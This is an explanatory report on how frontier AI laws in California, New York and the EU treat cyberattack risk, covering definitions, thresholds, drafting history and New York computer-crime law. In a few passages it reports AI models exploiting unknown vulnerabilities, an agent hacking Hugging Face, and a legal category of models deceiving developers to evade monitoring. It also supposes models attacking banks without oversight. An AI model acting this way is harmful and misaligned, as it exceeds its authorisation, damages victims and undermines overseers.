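# Cyberattack risk as a regulatory trigger in frontier AI legislation

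## What does it mean for cyberattack risk to trigger a law?

Frontier AI laws place duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. California enacted the first in the United States, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act, and they can use a voluntary code of practice to help them comply. All three regimes list cyberattacks among the dangers developers must plan for, along with biological and chemical weapons and models that escape human control.

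A trigger is a condition that brings a duty into force once it is met. The laws all use a size test to determine which developers have duties and a definition of harm to determine which risks those duties cover. Cyberattack risk is a trigger when it falls within that definition, and a developer that meets the size test must then assess the risk, publish information about it or report it to the state. Developers may still choose to study other risks, but the duties do not cover them.

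### Where the three regimes stand

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The law firm Davis Polk explains that the amendments brought it closer to California's law. Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

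| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Main dates | Enforcer | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Signed September 29, 2025; in effect from January 1, 2026 | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted, not yet in effect | Signed December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026; in effect from January 1, 2027 | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
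| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | In force; signing the code is voluntary | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

New York's regulators are preparing for the January start. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17 and that the Department of Financial Services has opened registration for large developers. Enforcement has already begun in Brussels. The AI Office can demand documents, test models, require safeguards and impose the fines in the table, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers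 from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

### Cyber terms, and what models can now do

Several computer security terms recur in these laws and in arguments about them. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security. An exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files, usually by encrypting them, and demands payment for their release. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm safety or the economy, such as power, water, hospitals and payments.

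Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should implement SB 53, that AI models have exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and serious. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that works through a task with software tools, hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Stan (2026) noted in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the intrusion came only days before the AI Office gained its powers. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. California's lawmakers settled the wording of SB 53 before most of this happened, and that wording now determines which of these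 events a developer must report to the state.

### The size test

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies that exceed both a training compute threshold and a revenue threshold. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general AI model that used more than 10^26 computing operations in training, including later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

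The EU threshold is ten times lower and less rigid, and it does not depend on revenue. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of the rule, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training passes 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact.

Computing power is a rough proxy for danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study that Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) pointed out that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below California's threshold, although US government testing found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. They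 added that more efficient training could produce riskier models that also stay below the threshold.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the size test every year, with the first review due by January 1, 2027. The review covers the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the harm definition, so California has no standing procedure for correcting which harms fall under the law. In New York, the State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates a new office whose annual report, due from 2028, can recommend updates to any part of the act.

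### The duties that depend on the harm definition

SB 53 calls its defined harm "catastrophic risk". In outline, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. A cyberattack that the model conducts without meaningful human oversight is one of those kinds. An earlier version of the bill also used a separate term, "dangerous capabilities", which lawmakers folded into catastrophic risk, so one definition now supports nearly all of the law. Six duties depend on it:

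- The published framework: a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. This document describes the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies and its use of outside assessors. The company reviews the framework at least once a year, and has 30 days to publish and justify any material change.
- Transparency reports: every frontier developer publishes basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Those facts have nothing to do with the harm definition. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, with their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.
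- Summaries of internal-use risk: a large frontier developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that it uses in-house. The default is every three months, but the company may specify another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.
- Incident reports: every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
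- The ban on false statements: no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.
- Whistleblower protection: employees who work on critical safety risks may tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employer may not retaliate. A large frontier developer must also run an anonymous internal channel.

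The whistleblower chapter repeats the definition but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model". A foundation model need not meet the computing threshold, so the chapter can protect an employee of a frontier developer even when the danger comes from a smaller model.

The civil penalty applies to fewer developers than the law's duties do. Only large frontier developers are liable for the penalty, which can be up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A frontier developer with lower revenue breaks the law if it conceals a critical safety incident, but it does not face that penalty.

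Under SB 53, each company sets its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalise it for departing from them. The law does not ban the release of a dangerous model. Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe this approach as "trust but verify", in which the state relies on companies' expertise, checks their claims and collects evidence for future policy. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

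In a law of this type, the definition of harm determines what evidence the state gets. If a kind of cyberattack falls outside that definition, the framework needs no threshold for it, and the transparency report need not mention any test for it. A misleading statement about that kind of attack would not breach the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, though other laws might apply.

### Risk that lies ahead and harm that has happened

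Some of these duties apply before anything has gone wrong. A large frontier developer must publish a framework because it meets the size test, even if it believes its model could not hack anything. The harm definition then determines what the framework must cover. A risk counts if it is "foreseeable and material", and the developer makes the first forecast of whether it is.

Incident reporting mostly looks back at events. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

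- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or theft of or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

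Only the deception category can apply when nobody has suffered any harm.

A cyberattack can fall under one trigger and not the other. Suppose a model breaks into a bank on its own initiative and steals $200 million. If the developer could have foreseen attacks of this type causing more than $1 billion in losses, its framework should already have dealt with them. But the theft would not be reportable if nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer, because the loss is below the $1 billion threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins described the bar for incident reports as high, which in their view lowers the burden on companies but may leave governments with less information for dealing with later harms.

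The California Report offers a rationale for both triggers. Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should draw on modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harm, which supports duties that apply before harm occurs. They also accepted that even perfectly designed safety rules will not prevent every bad outcome, so governments need a way to learn about failures.

The EU has a similar pairing. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The European trigger for incident reports is much easier to meet. According to the law firm BCLP, a developer has two days to report a serious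 and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Neither report requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be.

### The six parts of a harm definition

A harm definition may run to a single long sentence, but a lawyer applying it to a cyberattack has to settle six separate matters:

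- The act: what kind of conduct counts. SB 53 uses the word "cyberattack" and does not define it.
- The model's role: whether the model has to carry out the attack, or whether helping a human attacker is enough. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, SB 53 covers expert-level assistance. For cyberattacks it requires conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.
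- The causal link: how much the model has to matter to the outcome. SB 53 uses the phrase "materially contribute", so the model need not be the sole cause.
- The size of the loss: the number of casualties or the amount of damage. California and New York use fixed figures. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, refers to a "significant impact on the Union market" and contains no figure.
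- How losses are added up: which losses count, and whether separate victims' losses go into one total. SB 53 counts damage to tangible and intangible property from a single incident, and leaves out any fall in the value of equity.
- The exclusions: what the law removes even when everything else fits. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm involving other software to which the model did not materially contribute.

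A risk has to satisfy every part of the definition, so one narrow phrase can exclude an attack that the broader phrases cover. Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to write ransomware, directs each step of the operation and causes $3 billion in damage at 200 companies. This is plainly a cyberattack, and the damage is three times the threshold. But people supervised the model throughout, so the attack probably falls outside California's cyberattack clause. If the gang instead let the model choose the targets and break in unsupervised, the same damage could count, provided that the 200 break-ins amount to a "single incident", another term that SB 53 does not define.

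## How did California go from infrastructure attacks to any cyberattack?

Two California frontier AI bills, both by Senator Scott Wiener, have included a cyberattack clause. Wiener introduced the first, SB 1047, in February 2024. By June, its clause covered only attacks on critical infrastructure, and that limit was still in the bill when Governor Newsom vetoed it. The second, SB 53, was enacted with a clause that covers an attack on any target, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

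In 2024, legislators narrowed California's cyberattack clause by limiting which kinds of model involvement in an attack counted. The clause was broadest in July 2025, when it covered any help with a cyberattack on any target. By September, legislators had narrowed it again so that helping with an attack no longer counted.

| Version | Target | What the model does | Harm needed | Attacks that count together |
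|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, before the June 2024 amendments | Critical infrastructure | Enables an attack that would be much harder without it | $500 million in damage | One incident or several related ones |
| SB 1047, amendments proposed in June 2024 | Critical infrastructure | Causes or enables the harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | One incident or several related ones |
| SB 1047, as sent to the governor in September 2024 | Critical infrastructure | Conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | One attack or a series |
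| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | Any | Conducts or assists in the attack | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53, amendments proposed for July 16, 2025 | Any | Conducts or assists in the attack | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53, September 5, 2025, and as enacted | Any | Attacks with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | A single incident |

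### SB 1047 and critical infrastructure

SB 1047 was much stricter than SB 53. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a large model, build in the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", so the definition of that term would have affected which models a company could release, not only what it had to disclose.

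The four kinds of critical harm were cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes by a model acting largely on its own, and other grave harms of comparable severity.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a June 18 hearing, shows the proposed amendments marked on the older text. The older cyber clause required $500 million in damage, so it would not have covered an attack that shut down hospitals and killed many patients but did little financial damage. The amendments added "mass casualties" as an alternative to the damage requirement, without giving a number.

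The committee also removed a test that counted a model's capability only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model. For a cyberattack, the test depended on what the attackers could have done with other tools. The committee thought this was too generous to developers. It gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not cover because the robot's creator could have used a knife instead. The amendments replaced the test with a narrower exemption for publicly accessible information.

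The committee explained that change at length but gave no specific reason for the casualty test. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), a business lobby, opposed the bill, but the committee quoted only passages of its letter about other provisions, such as the shutdown duty.

Legislators amended SB 1047 three more times after June. The final text, recorded in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), required the damage to come from a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" an attack or series of attacks on critical infrastructure. A human attacker could still trigger the clause, but only by using detailed guidance from the model. A general explanation of how power stations control their equipment would probably not have been enough. The June analysis predates this wording, and the bill's text does not show who proposed it.

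The definition of critical infrastructure stayed the same from June to September. It covered "assets, systems, and networks, whether physical or virtual", if their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety. Besides power stations and dams, it could have included a payment network or a large cloud computing service. But the effect had to be "in the state", so an attack on a foreign port might not have counted unless California depended on it.

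SB 1047 also covered some attacks on targets other than infrastructure. Its clause on crimes applied if a model acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. A model that hacked a chain of shops on its own and stole $500 million would have met that test. The main gap was attacks on ordinary businesses by people using a model as a tool. SB 53 as enacted probably leaves the same gap.

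### What the veto changed

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to the bill's size test. He argued that a law aimed at only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to basic functions. The long passages that the Assembly committee later quoted from the message contain no objection to the cyber clause.

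He mentioned critical infrastructure only to say that state agencies were already analysing how AI might threaten it. He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not ask for a wider or narrower definition of cyberattack in these passages.

The veto still affected the clause indirectly, through the expert report that followed it. In that report, Bommasani and colleagues advised lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to the dangers people already face from older technology such as search engines. Their advice revived the comparison that the Assembly committee had taken out of SB 1047 a year earlier. In the argument over SB 53, the committee used the comparison to justify the bill's list of harms, and CalChamber used it to attack the list.

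### The widest version, in July 2025

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a July 16 hearing, describes the bill as Wiener amended it on July 8. In that version, a catastrophic risk had to involve a "dangerous capability", one of which was the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack".

By then, the definition no longer included critical infrastructure. The committee did not mention the omission, though it still used power grids to illustrate what a large cyberattack could do, so it was still concerned about infrastructure. One plausible explanation for the change is that SB 53 required less of developers, and a broad list of harms is easier to accept in a law about disclosure than in one that can block a release. But this is an inference, and the argument does not appear in Wiener's statement or the committee's commentary.

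The amendments prepared for the same hearing lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. The analysis explains several other amendments in detail, but this one appears only in the marked-up text, under the heading "clarifying amendments", even though it is a substantive change. Wiener agreed to it, and the committee did not identify who had asked for it.

Another July amendment would have required developers to tell the Attorney General the first time a model reached one of the dangerous-capability thresholds in their own safety protocols. A company with a threshold for help with cyberattacks would have had to report a model that crossed it, even if no attack had occurred. The requirement was gone from the bill by September.

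### What changed by September

The legislature rewrote the clause in amendments dated September 5. The July text listed cyberattacks separately as a dangerous capability, with no condition about human involvement. Another line covered crimes such as theft and extortion, but only if the model acted with "limited human intervention". The September text removed the list and put cyberattacks and crimes in one clause. Both now had to meet a stricter condition, that the conduct have "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

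Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons kept a line of their own, where a model's help still counts.

The same amendments cut "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" to "single incident". As a result, losses from separate incidents in a hacking campaign with many victims may no longer count together.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the cyber danger in almost the same way in its July and September analyses, noting in both that a model can write virus code and can find weaknesses by itself. The July bill covered both. The September text covers malicious code that a model writes and uses on its own, but probably not code that it writes for a human attacker.

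The law's opening findings raise a similar difficulty. AGORA's copy of the statute includes a finding that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", with AI-enabled hacking as an example. Malicious use normally involves a human who intends the harm. A court might cite the finding to support a generous reading of the clause, but a finding cannot easily override a condition in the definition itself.

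### Who asked for the changes?

The best evidence is CalChamber's July letter, written with other technology trade groups. The groups objected to the phrase "assist in a cyberattack", arguing that existing software can already do this. They compared misuse of AI models to criminals' use of ordinary computers and the internet for ransomware attacks on infrastructure. They also argued that listing a "single incident" beside a "scheme, or course of conduct" was contradictory, and that the longer phrase vastly expanded the bill.

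The letter went further and suggested that developers' safety protocols should leave out cyber threats altogether. The legislature refused that, but it accepted much of the rest:

| CalChamber's complaint or request in July | SB 53 by September 5 |
|---|---|
| The bill uses three overlapping terms for harm | "Dangerous capability" disappears as a separate term |
| "Assist in a cyberattack" describes what existing tools can do | Assistance no longer counts |
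| "Limited human intervention" is too loose | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| "Scheme, or course of conduct" makes the bill too broad | Only "single incident" remains |
| Leave out publicly available data and non-material contributions | New exclusions cover both, with conditions |
| Leave out blackmail and theft by deception | Extortion and theft by false pretense remain |
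| Leave out cyber threats | Cyberattacks remain, under the new condition |

In September the committee listed how legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including by "narrowing and refining various definitions" and adding exemptions. The list does not mention the cyber wording or "single incident", or link any change to a particular group. The clause closely matches CalChamber's letter, so the letter probably influenced it. But the words "no meaningful human oversight" do not appear in the letter as the committee quoted it, so CalChamber may not have proposed them. They were more likely modeled on SB 1047's clause on crimes, which used "oversight, intervention, or supervision" in the same order.

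After the September amendments, CalChamber wrote again with two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, still opposing the bill unless it changed further. Their remaining objections, as quoted, concerned trade secrets, whistleblowers, penalties and the bill's focus on large companies. They no longer complained about the cyber clause, which suggests that the new wording had met their concern.

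The Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, also called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and too broad. Its July letter is weaker evidence about the clause, because the group did not discuss cyberattacks and may have been responding to an earlier draft. It criticised a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was not in the July 8 text.

Supporters showed less interest in the exact wording. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that SB 53 addressed the risk of "AI-enabled hacking", a phrase it took from the report by Bommasani and colleagues. Anthropic wrote in support in September, praising the bill for relying on disclosure instead of technical mandates. Neither organization defended "assist in a cyberattack" or objected to its removal in the letters the committee reproduced. The committee warned, however, that some groups might not have had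 time to update their positions because the amendments had appeared only late the week before.

### The law does not define "cyberattack"

SB 53 defines twelve terms, including "affiliate", "deploy" and "property", but not "cyberattack". SB 1047 also left the word undefined, but its definition of critical infrastructure limited the kinds of attack that could count. SB 53 dropped that limit, so which attacks count depends more on how "cyberattack" is interpreted.

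The rest of the clause does not define "cyberattack." It covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, and a lawyer can look up the elements of each of those crimes. The clause's wording does not apply this test to cyberattacks. A cyberattack therefore need not match any crime, so criminal law offers guidance but no fixed definition.

Most large intrusions would probably count on any ordinary reading. Doubt is more likely in cases such as these:

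- Quiet copying: a model breaks into a company and copies its designs, but does not damage or disable anything. Some people would call this espionage, not an attack.
- Accidents: a model tries to finish a legitimate task, works around a security control and brings down a payment network. The word "attack" suggests hostile intent, and it is unclear whether a model must have any.
- Authorised testing: a security firm lets a model attack a client's network with permission, and the damage spreads to other companies.

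Developers must answer these questions first, to decide which risks their frameworks cover. The Attorney General could disagree, and a court would make the final decision. The ban on false statements has a good-faith exemption, so a company that chose a narrow but reasonable reading would run little risk under it. Two companies could therefore publish assessments of "cyberattack" risk that measure different things.

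There are reasons to leave "cyberattack" undefined. Attack methods change quickly, and a technical definition might leave out the next one. The high thresholds for casualties and damage also screen out minor incidents, so nobody needs to decide whether an ordinary phishing email is a cyberattack under SB 53. Ransomware is a form of extortion and hacking a bank for money is theft, so such attacks could count as those crimes even if a court read "cyberattack" narrowly. The missing definition matters most for attacks that destroy or disrupt systems without making the attacker any money.

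In the passages the committee quoted from their letters, opponents asked for a narrower clause but not for a definition. The September amendments narrowed the clause by changing what it said about the model's role and the number of incidents.

### What the yearly review can change

The Department of Technology must assess "recent evidence and developments" relevant to the law's purposes each year, but the list of possible recommendations covers only the three definitions in the size test. The list omits "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", and the law has no definition of "cyberattack" to update.

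This limit comes from the argument about which companies the law should cover. The July bill let the Attorney General change the definition of "large developer" by regulation. CalChamber objected to giving one official that power and suggested that yearly oversight by a legislative committee might work better. The September amendments removed the power and gave the department an advisory role instead. Similarly, SB 1047 let a state agency adjust the computing thresholds for a covered model, but not the list of critical harms.

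The factors the department must consider also suit the size test, and none of them concerns whether the law covers the right attacks. The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how complicated that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also follow a federal definition where that fits the purposes of SB 53.

If the department found that criminals were using frontier models to direct very large cyberattacks, and that the autonomy condition excluded those attacks, it could describe the problem as part of its evidence. But its formal recommendations could only propose changes to which models and companies the law covers, and a lower computing threshold would not bring those attacks into the definition. The legislature would have to amend the clause, which it can do at any time.

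Legislators may also lack evidence of the problem. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send them an anonymized annual report on critical safety incidents. The report covers only incidents that meet the definition, so it will omit cyberattacks that don't. Legislators would have to learn about those from news coverage, security researchers and the companies' voluntary disclosures.

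SB 1047 would have raised its $500 million threshold each year from 2026 in line with California's consumer prices. SB 53's definition fixes the threshold at $1 billion, which will become slightly easier to meet over time as inflation makes the same physical damage more expensive to repair.

### What did California gain and lose by dropping infrastructure?

The invented examples below show the effect of the infrastructure limit by applying the texts to the same attacks. The results assume that each attack counts as one incident.

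| Attack | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, July 8, 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals follow a model's precise instructions and do $700 million in damage to California's power grid | Covered | Not covered: damage too low | Not covered: damage too low |
| The same attack does $2 billion in damage | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered: people directed it |
| Criminals use malware written by a model to do $2 billion in damage to a chain of shops | Probably not covered, unless as a comparable "grave harm" | Covered | Probably not covered: people directed it |
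| A model acting alone extorts $2 billion from the same chain | Covered as a crime, not as a cyberattack | Covered | Covered |
| A model acting alone does $2 billion in damage to a port abroad | Doubtful under the cyber clause, which required an effect in California | Covered | Covered |

The clearest gain is simplicity, because a developer assessing an attack under SB 53 does not have to decide whether a software supplier, a car maker or a chain of shops counts as critical infrastructure. This fits how cyber capabilities work, since a model that can find an unknown flaw in widely used software can threaten both shops and hospitals. The developer also no longer has to consider whether the damage would be felt in California, which would be hard to predict for software used worldwide.

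The gain in coverage is smaller than it first appears. SB 1047's clause on crimes already covered many autonomous attacks on ordinary targets. The July version of SB 53 added a large new group, human-directed attacks on ordinary targets, but the September amendments removed most of them.

California lost coverage of the grid attacks in the first two rows of the table because the legislature doubled the damage threshold and limited SB 53 to attacks in which the model acts without meaningful oversight. Removing the infrastructure limit did not cause this loss, since a clause that covers every target includes power grids and hospitals. The legislature could have removed that limit without making the other two changes.

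Dropping the reference to critical infrastructure removed the option of giving it special treatment. A long power cut can leave people without heating, delay ambulances and close schools, and much of that harm is not property damage. SB 1047 partly allowed for this through its lower damage threshold and its reference to critical infrastructure. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. SB 53 has no such board, and it applies the same $1 billion test to an attack on a power grid as to an attack on a chain of shops.

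## How does New York's RAISE Act cover a cyberattack?

The RAISE Act's current definition of harm explicitly includes cyberattacks, using wording copied from California. Governor Hochul signed this definition on March 27, 2026, and only this version will apply when the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Many summaries still describe the definition lawmakers passed in June 2025, which did not mention cyberattacks and covered a hack only if the same conduct would have been a crime if a human had done it.

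### The June 2025 definition

The bill that the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), called its defined harm "critical harm", as SB 1047 had. To qualify, an event had to kill or seriously injure 100 or more people, or do $1 billion or more in damage to "rights in money or property". A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause the harm or "materially" enable it, by one of two routes:

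- Weapons: the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Crimes by a model: a model acts with "no meaningful human intervention" and does something that would be a crime under New York's Penal Law if a human did it. The crime must be one that requires "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". Soliciting or aiding such a crime also counts.

The bill never uses the word "cyberattack", and it uses "cybersecurity" only once, in a passage about how developers protect their own models. ASIS International's *New York's RAISE Act Would Require Security Protocols from Leading AI Developers*, a summary for security professionals, describes the danger as "automated crime", which is fair because a hack is one of many crimes that could qualify.

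The definition also mattered more in this version because the bill banned a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A developer would have had to decide before release whether its model's hacking ability could lead to a qualifying crime.

### Which crime would a hack be?

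A lawyer applying this clause to a hack would start with Article 156 of the Penal Law, which covers computer offences. The main ones, as reproduced in *New York State Law*, an online digest of the state's criminal code, are these:

| Offence | What the person does | State of mind | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use of a computer | Uses or accesses a computer without authorisation | Knowingly | Misdemeanour |
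| Computer trespass | Does the same to further a felony, or gains access to protected material such as medical records or trade secrets | Knowingly, plus intent to commit a felony or knowledge of gaining that access | Felony |
| Computer tampering, fourth degree | Gets in without authorisation and alters or destroys someone else's data or program | Intentionally | Misdemeanour |
| Computer tampering, first degree | Does the same and causes more than $50,000 in damage | Intentionally | Felony |
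| Unlawful duplication, first degree | Copies data without any right to, and takes more than $2,500 in value from the owner or acts to further a felony | Intentionally, or with intent to commit a felony | Felony |

The two middle degrees of computer tampering have damage thresholds of $1,000 and $3,000. Second-degree tampering also covers a person who causes a patient serious physical injury by altering or destroying medical records, if the person knew of that risk and ignored it. This is the closest Article 156 comes to covering a cyberattack that hurts people.

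"Without authorization" means that the person had no permission and either knew this or had been notified of it. Under the definitions in FindLaw's *Offenses involving computers; definition of terms*, knowingly using code that gets around a security measure is presumptive evidence that the access was unauthorized.

Suppose a model running unsupervised breaks into a cloud storage company, wipes its customers' files and causes $2 billion in damage. Outwardly, this matches first-degree computer tampering. Ransomware would match too, because encrypting a file alters it, and the demand for payment could also be extortion. Any destructive attack big enough to cause critical harm would far exceed the tampering offense's $50,000 threshold.

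A flood of traffic that knocks a payment network offline is harder to match to an offence. It may not alter or destroy any data, so it might not count as tampering. It could count as unauthorised use, because the Penal Law defines "access" broadly enough to include communicating with a computer. But a prosecutor would still have to show that sending traffic to a public-facing system was "without authorization".

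### How would a court judge a model's state of mind?

Each of these offences has a mental element, which the Penal Law describes in human terms. The New York State Senate's *Culpability; definitions of terms* defines an "act" as "a bodily movement" and "conduct" as an act or omission together with "its accompanying mental state". A model has no body, and whether it has mental states is disputed. These definitions govern the Penal Law, and the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law, but a court could still consult them because the June clause referred to Penal Law crimes.

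The phrase "if committed by a human" solves the problem of the body, since the court imagines a person doing what the model did. It does not settle what that person is thinking. A court could have approached this in several ways:

- Supply the state of mind: assume that the imagined person had whatever intent the crime requires. Almost any break-in would then qualify, and some accidents might too.
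- Infer it from behaviour: ask what a jury would conclude about a person who took the same steps. If the model used stolen passwords and deleted the logs afterwards, the jury would probably find intent.
- Require it of the model: demand proof that the model itself had a "conscious objective", which is how the New York State Senate's *Culpability; definitions of culpable mental states* (2014) defines acting intentionally. The clause might then never apply, because nobody knows how to prove such a thing.

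Inferring intent from behaviour is the most workable of these approaches. It gives the mental element some effect without requiring a ruling on whether the model is conscious, and courts already infer human defendants' intent this way. The evidence would be records of the model's actions and any reasoning it wrote down.

The analogy still produces some odd results. Article 156 gives a defence to a person who had reasonable grounds to believe they had authorisation. Suppose a criminal convinces a model that a bank has hired it to test the bank's security, and the model then does $1 billion in damage. A human in the model's position might have a good defence, so the conduct might not "constitute a crime" and the loss might not be critical harm, even though the bank would have lost just as much.

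### "Knowingly" is missing from the list

The Penal Law defines four culpable states of mind: intentionally, knowingly, recklessly and with criminal negligence. The June bill listed intent, recklessness and gross negligence but left out "knowingly", the state of mind required for unauthorised use of a computer and for one form of computer trespass.

On a strict reading, crimes that require only knowledge fall outside the bill. New York law distinguishes intent from knowledge. A person acts intentionally when they aim to cause a result or engage in the conduct, and knowingly when they are aware of what they are doing or of the relevant circumstances. The New York State Senate's *Construction of statutes with respect to culpability requirements* also refers to "a specific kind of intent or knowledge", which suggests that the two are different.

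It seems better to read "intent" as including knowledge. Knowing wrongdoing is usually worse than reckless wrongdoing, so it would be strange for lawmakers to cover reckless crimes and leave out knowing ones. The drafters also included "gross negligence", which is not one of the Penal Law's four terms, so they seem to have been using general legal language, in which "intent" often includes knowledge.

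The gap would rarely have affected a very large attack. Destroying data, altering it, or copying it to deprive the owner of its value are all crimes whose definitions mention intent. The doubtful cases are those where the closest matching crime is unauthorised use, such as the flood of traffic, or a model that reads secret files without changing or copying them.

"Gross negligence" probably meant something close to criminal negligence, which is failing to notice a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. None of the computer offences in the table uses that standard. The standard could have mattered if a model carelessly disabled a hospital's systems and patients died, because New York has a separate crime of criminally negligent homicide.

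### The clause on intervening humans

The June bill had a separate rule for harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor". The harm did not count as a result of the developer's activities unless all of these conditions held:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
- The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as "a probable consequence" of those activities.
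- A different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

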